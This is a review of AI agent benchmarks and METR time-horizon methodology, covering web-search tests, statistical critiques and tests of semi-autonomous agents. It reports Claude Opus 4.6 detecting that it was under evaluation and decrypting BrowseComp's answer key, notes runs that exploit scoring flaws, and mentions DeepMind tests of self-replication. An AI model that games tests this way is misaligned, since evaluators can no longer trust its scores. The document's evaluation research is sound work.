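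Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) built *LABBench2* as a harder successor to an earlier benchmark because models had come close to perfect scores, or passed people, on parts of the original. The new test has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which require a written answer instead of a choice from a list. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original. Web search and code helped a lot with papers, patents and clinical trials, but the database questions, which draw on 43 sources, remained among the hardest. Models could work well on a DNA sequence they were given, especially with code, but did very badly when they had to fetch it themselves.

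A better scaffold closes some of this gap. In *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), a scaffold with biological knowledge and tools raised the average score of four models on the database questions from 3.1% to 27.6%. On sequence questions, all four scored 66% to 75%. LABBench2 has no human baseline, so the 27.6% can't be compared with a biologist's score. The experts' 74.8% can't serve as that baseline, because the new questions require more obscure records and aren't multiple choice.

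### Long tasks on the live web

Most of these tests involve finding one fact. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on longer errands across several websites, such as finding ten knee surgeons in New York, checking each one's profile and putting them in a spreadsheet. The agent uses an ordinary browser on the live web and works from screenshots.

To collect realistic material, the researchers had 248 people in the US and UK label parts of their own browsing history. The labelled sessions were mostly short, so an LLM joined related ones into 90 longer tasks. The researchers wrote 30 more tasks from their own needs, and an LLM drafted the other 80, which people reviewed. Fewer than half of the 200 tasks therefore come directly from recorded sessions, and perhaps nobody ever did any of those combined tasks in one sitting.

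Each task has about six rubric items, such as "report the predicted snowfall from this forecast". Jang and colleagues first considered the usual method, in which an LLM reads the whole run and gives a single pass or fail. On 120 runs that people also graded, this method agreed with the human grades 75% of the time. Checking each item separately, and passing a run only if it met every item, raised agreement to 93%. Checking items separately also measures partial progress. On hard tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 met an average of 53% of the items but completed only 11% of the tasks.

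| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46 tasks) | Hard (109 tasks) | All 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% |

Opus 4.6 often kept researching until it ran out of steps, without writing the document the user asked for. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote a long, correct plan, then stopped after a few actions. Both got stuck on tasks with many parallel parts, such as planning a visit to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums.

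Some of the failures were due to the limit of 100 steps, which took Opus 4.6 about half an hour and cost about $2.50. Opus 4.6 reached the limit on 39% of tasks and completed many more tasks when the researchers doubled the limit. Its score of 44.5% is for the 100-step limit, and newer models have since come out.

People supplied browsing histories for Odysseys and graded some of the agents' runs, but Jang and colleagues report no human attempts at the tasks. A careful person would probably finish most of them eventually, but we can only guess how long the stadium tour would take or how many people would forget one of its conditions. Without a human baseline, the agents' 44.5% result shows that they had room to improve, but not whether they did worse than people would.

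### How access changes the test

#### Leaked answers

An agent with a browser may find a test's answers online instead of working them out. GAIA kept the answers to 300 of its questions private, partly for this reason. BrowseComp's answers have leaked onto some web pages, and Anthropic corrected its scores for Opus 4.6 after a better detection method found previously missed cases. It marked three more of the single agent's answers wrong, which lowered that score by 0.24 points. For the team of agents, it blocked the leaking pages and repeated 11 questions, and the team still solved eight.

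The known leaks therefore changed the result very little, but the detection may still have missed some, as its first version did.

A more troubling case is evaluation awareness, when a model recognizes that it is probably taking a test. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that the model worked out it was taking BrowseComp and got the correct answers from the benchmark's own key. A person could cheat this way too, but researchers can tell people not to and watch their screens. To check an agent, someone has to read a long record of its actions or build a tool that does.

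#### Live web or frozen copy

Web pages change, which can make a right answer wrong, so GAIA's questions often name a date or a version of a page, as the astronaut question does. Mialon and colleagues still expect the test to decay as pages disappear. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that an agent can get the same GAIA question right on one run and wrong on the next, partly because its search results differ. Several runs per question give a more reliable score than one.

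The alternative to searching the live web is to search a fixed collection of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) uses a collection in which some documents contain the evidence and others only look relevant. Every agent searches the same collection, so researchers can change one part of the setup and measure the effect. With a better search tool, agents answered more questions correctly and needed fewer searches. *CAFE* (2026) uses both versions to explain that live search is closer to real browsing, but that its changing results limit controlled comparison.

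A frozen collection makes the task easier in some ways, because it certainly contains the evidence and every page loads. BrowseComp's human scores come from people searching the live web, so they are not a proper baseline for agents on the frozen version. A fair test would let people search the same collection, although they could not use their usual search engine.

#### Databases that only one side can open

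The people who answered LitQA2 could read journals through their institutions' subscriptions. *EMBL AI Librarian* has the full text only of papers that Europe PMC makes available, so its test used only the 91 LitQA2 questions whose source papers were available there. On those questions, GPT-5.4 scored 17.6% without search, 70.3% with ordinary web search and 78.9% with the tool. It answered about eight more questions correctly with the tool than with web search, but the selection of questions favored the tool because its database contained every answer. On the excluded questions, a person with a university login might have found answers that the agent could not reach.

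Websites can also block agents. Mialon and colleagues checked that the pages behind GAIA's questions did not disallow bots, and Jang and colleagues filtered out browsing sessions that required a login. These choices are sensible for a public test, but much professional work happens behind logins and paywalls, so the tests cover the part of the web where agents face the fewest obstacles. When a site blocked access in Odysseys, Opus 4.6 sometimes fetched an old copy from the Wayback Machine, a public archive, which a person might not have thought to do.

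A report that compares people and agents should list the databases each could use. If the purpose is to compare skill, both should have access to the same ones. If the purpose is to judge what an attacker could do, the agent should have whatever subscriptions and accounts an attacker could realistically get for it.

### Is better search the same as better work?

By 2024, an agent may already have been better than people usually are at work that is mostly finding and summarising sources. Skarlinski and colleagues used an agent, PaperQA2, to write 240 articles on human genes that already had Wikipedia articles. Experts graded statements from both sets without knowing which were the agent's. The cited source did not support 13.5% of the agent's statements, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Each article took the agent about eight minutes and cost $4.48. But volunteers write Wikipedia, and a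 specialist with a day for each gene might have done better than either.

Models that outperformed experts on hard questions did not necessarily outperform them at their jobs. Models were already ahead of the specialists on GPQA when OpenAI released GDPval, a test of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, in 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the results without knowing who had produced them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that they rated the best model's work as at least equal to the human expert's in just under half of the tasks. That level is out of date, since performance had roughly tripled in a single generation of models. But Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested newer models on its own work in November 2026.

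One explanation is that whoever writes a search test has already chosen the question and made sure it has one correct answer. At work, people have to choose the question themselves, judge which sources to trust and notice when the information isn't there. LABBench2 tests part of this judgement by asking why a panel of experts excluded a particular study from a medical review, without giving the model a checklist of possible faults.

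One obstacle to a dangerous project is that the public facts it needs may be scattered over hundreds of papers. A good search agent can remove that obstacle, and BrowseComp results suggest that agents now find such facts much better than a person with a search engine and two hours. BrowseComp does not test whether an agent can tell a sound procedure from a flawed one, or whether a novice would notice if the agent chose badly.

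## Measuring task length in human working time

BrowseComp and GAIA each produce a percentage that applies only to their own questions, so it is hard to tell how much more work an agent could take over when its score rises by 30 points. METR's time horizon measures task length by how long skilled people need to do the task, a scale that has meaning outside the test. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time.

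### From timed people to a curve

The method starts with tasks of very different lengths, and Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 of them for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, took from a minute to 30 hours, and the remaining seven were the eight-hour problems of RE-Bench. Nearly all the tasks concerned software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program could score every one.

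| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data to a new format, and write a script that does it |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a program that tests trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

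METR then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. People nearly always succeeded at the single steps, but only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

METR defines a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person. In a 2026 METR piece on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa puts the effect of this choice at about 25%, as in this example. If METR has no usable successful attempt, it relies on an estimate by a researcher or an expert.

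Next, METR runs each agent about eight times on every task and records each run as a pass or a fail. For tasks scored on a scale, the pass mark is based on human performance. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Staff also look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, according to METR's continually updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

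Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

P is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's human time, H is the 50% time horizon (the human time at which P is one half), and b is how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by e⁻ᵇ, which is about 0.55 if b is 0.6.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours, or 240 minutes, and a b of 0.6. At 80% success the odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore the t for which

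0.6 × log₂(240 ÷ t) = 1.386.

Dividing by 0.6 gives log₂(240 ÷ t) = 2.31, so 240 ÷ t is about 4.96 and t is about 48 minutes. The same curve gives a 65% chance of success on a two-hour task and 35% on an eight-hour one. The 80% horizon of 48 minutes is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon of 240 minutes, which is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

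The formula also gives a 99% horizon of about 71 seconds, but that number is calculated rather than measured. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that a curve like METR's predicts if runs are independent.

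When an agent has a 50% success rate, the benefit of a second try depends on how its failures are spread across tasks. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of two tries would succeed 75% of the time. If the agent always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and solved the rest half the time, that figure would be only about 58%.

### What a four-hour horizon does not mean

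A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. An agent may also run for two days on something a person would finish in an hour, so a two-day run doesn't imply a two-day horizon.

A four-hour time horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do any job that takes a person four hours. METR's testers start each task without knowing the code or its history, like a new employee or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tested the method on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A repair that takes a maintainer 15 minutes could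 therefore count as a task of 75 minutes to four and a half hours.

Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. Kwa notes that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent with a four-hour horizon on software might manage only two to six minutes of such work. A software horizon is an equally unreliable guide to the length of laboratory procedure an agent could plan.

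An employer can't hand over every task below the 50% horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially if mistakes are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't halve the remaining human work, because an agent that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

#### Why a thousand one-hour problems are not a thousand-hour task

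METR counts something as one task only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour. Debugging a complicated system is harder to divide, because each repair may expose a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried, and extra people can't start on step ten before someone finishes step nine.

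Counting the thousand problems as one task would also distort the score. An agent that solves 99% of such problems would get about 990 right, but its chance of getting all of them right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. It would almost always fail if the problems were graded as a single thousand-hour task.

METR applies the same rule to searching for one fact in ten million words, since many readers could each search a part. Much of the searching in BrowseComp could be divided in a similar way. A question that a person can't answer in two hours may require many separate tries instead of one long chain of reasoning, so an agent can do very well on such questions without having a long time horizon.

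### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues first reported that the leading models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for the best public models by March 2025. The 80% horizons were shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with 207.

The researchers also read a sample of failed runs to see what had improved. In 12 of its 31 failures, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 repeated an action that hadn't worked. OpenAI's later o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but it gave up too early in half of its failures. The tasks o1 failed were also harder.

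In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14.

| Model | Horizon in the first version | Horizon in version 1.1 | 95% interval in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
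| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

Horizons tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. Both sets of estimates cover mostly the same models, so the difference comes largely from the tasks. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it had no fixed rule for choosing them.

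The new suite soon became too easy. In March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the suite took longer than 30 hours, so the data could no longer show where a strong model's success rate begins to fall.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added tasks that are much longer and more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An increase from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours is almost five doublings in 20 months, or about one every four months, though METR changed the tasks during that period.

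A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between version 1.1's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The fast recent pace has therefore continued, but these figures don't show that it has sped up again.

#### Work that needs judgement

Models still do worse than people on some work that needs judgement and gives no quick feedback. Newsroom America reports that this is likely because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer at once. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses what to study next.

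METR saw a milder version of this problem in 2025, when Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. The November update also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score. Models may therefore be behind on judgement but still improving, though the 27-hour figure can't be applied to judgement either way.

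Company records also suggest that everyday work is harder than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

These multiples probably exaggerate the problem. Naam derived the METR figures from models' scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results, not from runs on METR's tasks. If the companies also counted the hours of staff who know their own code, the difference in working time between maintainers and contractors could explain a factor of 5 to 18. Even so, a company that expected its agents to complete 27-hour projects in its own systems would probably be disappointed.

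### How good are the human times?

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite had no usable measured time. The human times are therefore least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the best models.

Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR (2026), examined how far off the times might be, using tasks that had several successful attempts or both an attempt and an estimate. About 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. A task that METR estimates at 12 hours could easily take three hours or 48 hours.

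Such errors probably lead METR to overestimate the length of its longest tasks, because the largest of many noisy estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. Barry's rough correction for this lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but he can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. As a simpler check, he treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

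METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times, which makes tasks seem shorter than they are. Suppose that one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six. METR records two hours, although two of the three people needed more than six. ErnestScribbler accounted for such failures in a November 2026 reanalysis, which raised agents' horizons by 28% to 47%. An agent rated at four hours would then have a horizon of 5.1 to 5.9 hours.

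METR deliberately excluded failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. How much weight these attempts deserve therefore depends on why people stopped. Six hours of serious effort without success is good evidence that a task takes longer than six hours, but an attempt abandoned out of boredom is very weak evidence. The 28% to 47% is probably best read as an upper range for this correction.

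#### Why the growth rate is more secure

ErnestScribbler's corrections moved the doubling time by less than 10%, because METR calculates it from the logarithm of the horizon. If every human time is too short by a factor of 1.4, each true horizon is 1.4H, and

log₂(1.4H) = log₂ H + log₂ 1.4 ≈ log₂ H + 0.49.

Every point on the chart moves up by the same half a doubling, and the slope stays the same.

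An error in METR's times that grows with the length of the task would change the measured growth rate of horizons. Suppose that horizons grow 16-fold over 18 months, but METR measures 32-fold growth because of this error. METR would count five doublings, one every 3.6 months, instead of four, one every 4.5 months.

Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs whose times are estimates for people who know the code. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on these repairs, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. The researchers suspect that the estimates understate how long contractors would need, especially for the easier repairs. If so, the range of task lengths looks wider than it is, which could make horizons appear to double faster than they do.

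Because METR is missing some measurements, its estimates could contain the same kind of error. Kwa says a colleague pointed out that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of long tasks, it could also be wrong about how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. If it did, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

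More human attempts would settle much of this, but they are expensive. Two successful attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of skilled work. If half of all attempts failed, as in the first version of the suite, and the failures took as long as the successes, the total would double to 6,400 hours, or $960,000 at $150 an hour.

### How much depends on the curve

For the strongest models, the choice of curve matters almost as much as the human times. Barry showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

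The logistic curve has a single slope, b, which has to fit both easy and hard tasks. It predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve falls below 80% success at a shorter task length but reaches 50% at a longer one. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR's estimates also contained a mistake that made the curves too flat, and correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

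A few tasks can change the estimate just as much. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has made public reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because the model did so well on RE-Bench. It always succeeded on one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are real. But Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

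#### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used the results of all 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time.

The curve is close to METR's straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for a model. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

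The flexible curve also better predicted success on tasks the researchers had left out of the fitting, by all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new and old curves are almost the same. The criticism therefore changes the earlier part of the trend more than the estimates for current models.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to human time. Once rescaled, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's horizons may therefore be a good measure of how capable models are at software, even where they are inaccurate as measures of human working time.

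Nobody knows whether task difficulty keeps rising steadily with human working time beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again, a future model's time horizon would increase sharply with little gain in ability, whereas if difficulty rises steeply, even a large gain in ability would barely lengthen the horizon.

#### What the curve cannot predict or explain

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable statistical models to the version 1.1 data. The models fit equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly. An extrapolation to tasks of a month or a year therefore depends mostly on which model the forecaster prefers. The meaning of such a horizon is also unclear, because METR's tasks are for one person working alone, while most projects that take months need several people.

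The logistic curve also does not explain why agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and finds it useful for ranking models. But it treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark and the curve as a convenient shape that is not based on a theory of how reasoning breaks down.

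*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns against reading the curve as the risk of failure at each moment of a long task. That reading assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as reliable as a short task with the same number of steps. The assumption failed in a controlled test with two models, but the test did not involve agents, so it doesn't show how large the error is in METR's data.

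### Comparing models with people's own success rate

METR's testers also failed more often as tasks got longer, so a fixed 50% success rate doesn't match human performance at every task length. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which uses this fact to build an alternative measure, fits the same kind of curve to the human attempts and finds that people's 50% horizon was only 98 minutes. The curve puts their success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22%. To be given a 16-hour horizon, an agent must succeed on half of such tasks, which is more than twice the rate for the people who timed them.

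The proposed human-relative horizon is the length of task up to which a model is more reliable than people. It lies where the two curves cross. If b and H describe the model, and bₕ and Hₕ describe people, the curves cross at the t for which

b(log₂ H − log₂ t) = bₕ(log₂ Hₕ − log₂ t),

and therefore

log₂ t = (b log₂ H − bₕ log₂ Hₕ) ÷ (b − bₕ).

In the first version of METR's data, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.58, while human testers had a horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of 0.39. Their success curves cross at log₂ t ≈ 8.1, or about four and a half hours, where both succeeded about 36% of the time. GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones.

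The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every seven months over the same period. The human-relative horizon also grows without limit as a model's slope approaches the human slope, because the denominator in its formula approaches zero. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to this, with a slope of 0.40 against about 0.38 for people, which gave it a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. According to the post, that number should not be taken literally, because both curves predict almost no success on tasks that long.

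METR replies that its testers were not motivated enough for their failure rate to represent what people can do. METR paid extra for speed or success, but someone who is stuck after five hours and doubts they will get a bonus has little reason to continue. An employee responsible for the same project would probably ask for help or come back to it the next day.

If well-motivated people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the post's estimate of Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon drops from 840,000 years to 36 minutes. The projected date when models overtake people on tasks of every length moves much less, from around mid-2026 to the end of that year.

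The argument against treating 50% as human level is sound, but the alternative depends on how often capable, motivated people fail at very long tasks, where METR has the fewest attempts. Comparing agents and people directly on the same tasks requires neither a fixed 50% threshold nor an estimate of where two extrapolated curves cross. METR's November finding that public models usually match or beat its testers on coding and optimization tasks comes from such a comparison. It fits the post's projection for the existing testers fairly well, but it has the same weakness if those testers were poorly motivated.

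The fixed percentage is still the better measure for some questions about danger. If an agent could complete a harmful project one time in five, that chance would matter just as much even when most experts also failed at the project.

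## Designing tests of semi-autonomous agents

A time horizon describes how an agent performs when it receives a task and then works alone. In practice, people who use agents answer the agents' questions, check their results and step in when something breaks, and an attacker could do the same. A test of a semi-autonomous agent therefore has to specify what help people give the agent as carefully as it specifies the task.

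### What people still do

One way to define an agent's degree of autonomy is by the work it leaves to people.

| What people still do | What the agent does | What researchers can record |
|---|---|---|
| Set subgoals | Carries out one stage at a time | Each instruction and how much planning it contains |
| Answer questions | Plans the work and asks for missing facts | The questions and what each answer revealed |
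| Approve actions | Proposes actions and waits for permission | How many proposals people rejected or changed |
| Repair mistakes | Works until something goes wrong | The number of repairs and the time they took |
| Set only the goal | Everything else | The original instructions |

A person can help an agent in several ways during one project, and counting interventions doesn't measure how much they contributed. A person who approves fifty harmless commands contributes less than one who points out that the agent is working on the wrong gene. Approval is usually a safety measure, but it can also raise an agent's score when the person rejects actions that would have made the result worse.

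Early tests of dangerous capabilities had to account for help because agents could finish so little alone. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested, among other things, whether Gemini 1.0 models could acquire resources and set up copies of themselves on other computers. They divided these tasks into milestones and let agents attempt later milestones even after failing earlier ones, so that an early failure did not hide what an agent could do afterwards.

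Phuong and colleagues also had an expert choose among several actions that the model proposed, and measured this help in bits of information. Choosing one of four options supplies at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so doing this at 20 steps supplies up to 40 bits. Counting bits puts different kinds of help on one scale but doesn't measure the skill they require. Rejecting three absurd suggestions supplies as many bits as finding the one sound procedure among four plausible ones, which a novice couldn't do.

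The models of 2024 are out of date, but researchers still use milestones to award partial credit and to find where long tasks go wrong.

### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 100 steps 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds 90% of the time. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

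n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p,

which gives about 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. Making errors ten times rarer lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that nobody fixes them. Real agents often notice a mistake and try again. If an agent that gets 99% of steps right fixes nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, and its success rate on 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. To recover, an agent needs feedback that reveals the error and a way to undo it. A failed software test reveals a bug at once, but a wrong figure in a report may go unnoticed, and an agent can't restore a file after deleting the only copy.

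A person can also help the agent recover from errors. The 99% agent makes an average of one error per 100 steps, so its success rate rises from 37% to 74% if someone is willing to repair one mistake, and to 92% if they will repair two. An agent that usually fails alone may therefore need little help to succeed, provided its user can recognise the mistakes.

### Do long tasks reveal more than short ones?

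A low score on a long task may reflect only this accumulation of ordinary errors. To check, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose dividing the task into stages and running the same agent on each stage from a correct starting point. Researchers multiply the stage success rates to predict how often the agent should complete the whole task, then compare the prediction with how often it does so when working from beginning to end.

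Suppose an agent succeeds at each of four software repairs 80% of the time. Its predicted success rate for all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If it completes the full task only 10% of the time, something beyond the difficulty of the separate repairs is lowering its success rate. Peng and colleagues measure this gap with what they call the horizon residual, the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the observed rate. In this example, the residual is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 1.41. A residual of zero means that the success rates on the short stages account for the result, and a negative one means that the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it recovered from errors.

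The comparison is reliable only if the stages are chosen well. Telling an agent to "find the bug, then change the data model" does some of its planning for it, and running the stages separately can give it more total time than one continuous run. Researchers can't tell from a positive residual alone what caused it. They would have to change one thing at a time, for instance by clearing the agent's history while leaving its earlier work in place.

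Existing studies suggest that agents can do much worse when they build on their own earlier work. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a test with 304 software bugs arranged in 100 sequences. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one began from correct code, but only 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Of 663 later failures in the sequences, 318 were on bugs that the same agents had fixed from correct code. Chance probably accounts for some of those 318, because an agent that fixes a bug once may fail on a second try from the same starting point. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop of about 22 percentage points in the overall rate.

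In SWE-Milestone, a second test that Peng and colleagues discuss, scores were roughly 80% or more on separate milestones, but the best score for continuous work was 38%. Neither study multiplied its stage results to predict the result for the full task, and Peng and colleagues found no study that had carried out their whole procedure. There is good evidence that long tasks can expose problems that short tests miss, particularly an agent's trouble with its own earlier mistakes, but it is still unknown how much of the decline in scores these problems explain.

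#### How failures change with length

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so repeating a failed click 50 times does not make a short task count as a long one.

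In the study's tests of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, success typically held up at first as tasks grew longer, then fell sharply. If the agents were equally reliable at every step, each added step would remove the same proportion of the remaining success, so the largest drop in percentage points would come at the start. A sudden later drop suggests that the added steps were harder, or that the agent's growing history made them harder. The study can't separate these explanations. The task length at which success collapsed also varied greatly. Small extensions were enough on websites and with the robot, while the agents managed longer tasks on operating systems and databases.

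Wang and colleagues then sorted more than 3,100 failures into seven types. They conclude that bad planning and memory problems become the main obstacles as tasks grow. In one example, an agent looking for a new product applied the right filter but, many pages later, added a refurbished item to the cart. The requirement was still in the text available to the model, so more storage alone would not have helped.

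An LLM assigned most of the failure labels. On 40 failures, it agreed closely with one human annotator, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two human annotators agreed less with each other, at 0.61, so the categories are partly open to interpretation. Forgetting an early instruction is nearly impossible in a two-step task, so some of the shift towards memory failures comes from giving agents more to remember. These failures may also be less common in current models than in the older ones tested.

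### Partial credit, time and money

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench shows how much grading and budgets affect a score. Its agents work through a terminal, a text window for typing commands, on projects such as repairing a climate analysis or reproducing an experiment. For the original 46 tasks, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, divided each project into subtasks and calculated the score as a weighted average:

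R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here r is the score on each of the K subtasks, from 0 to 1, and w is that subtask's weight. If an agent completes three of four equally weighted subtasks, R is 0.75. A run counts as a success if R is at least 0.95.

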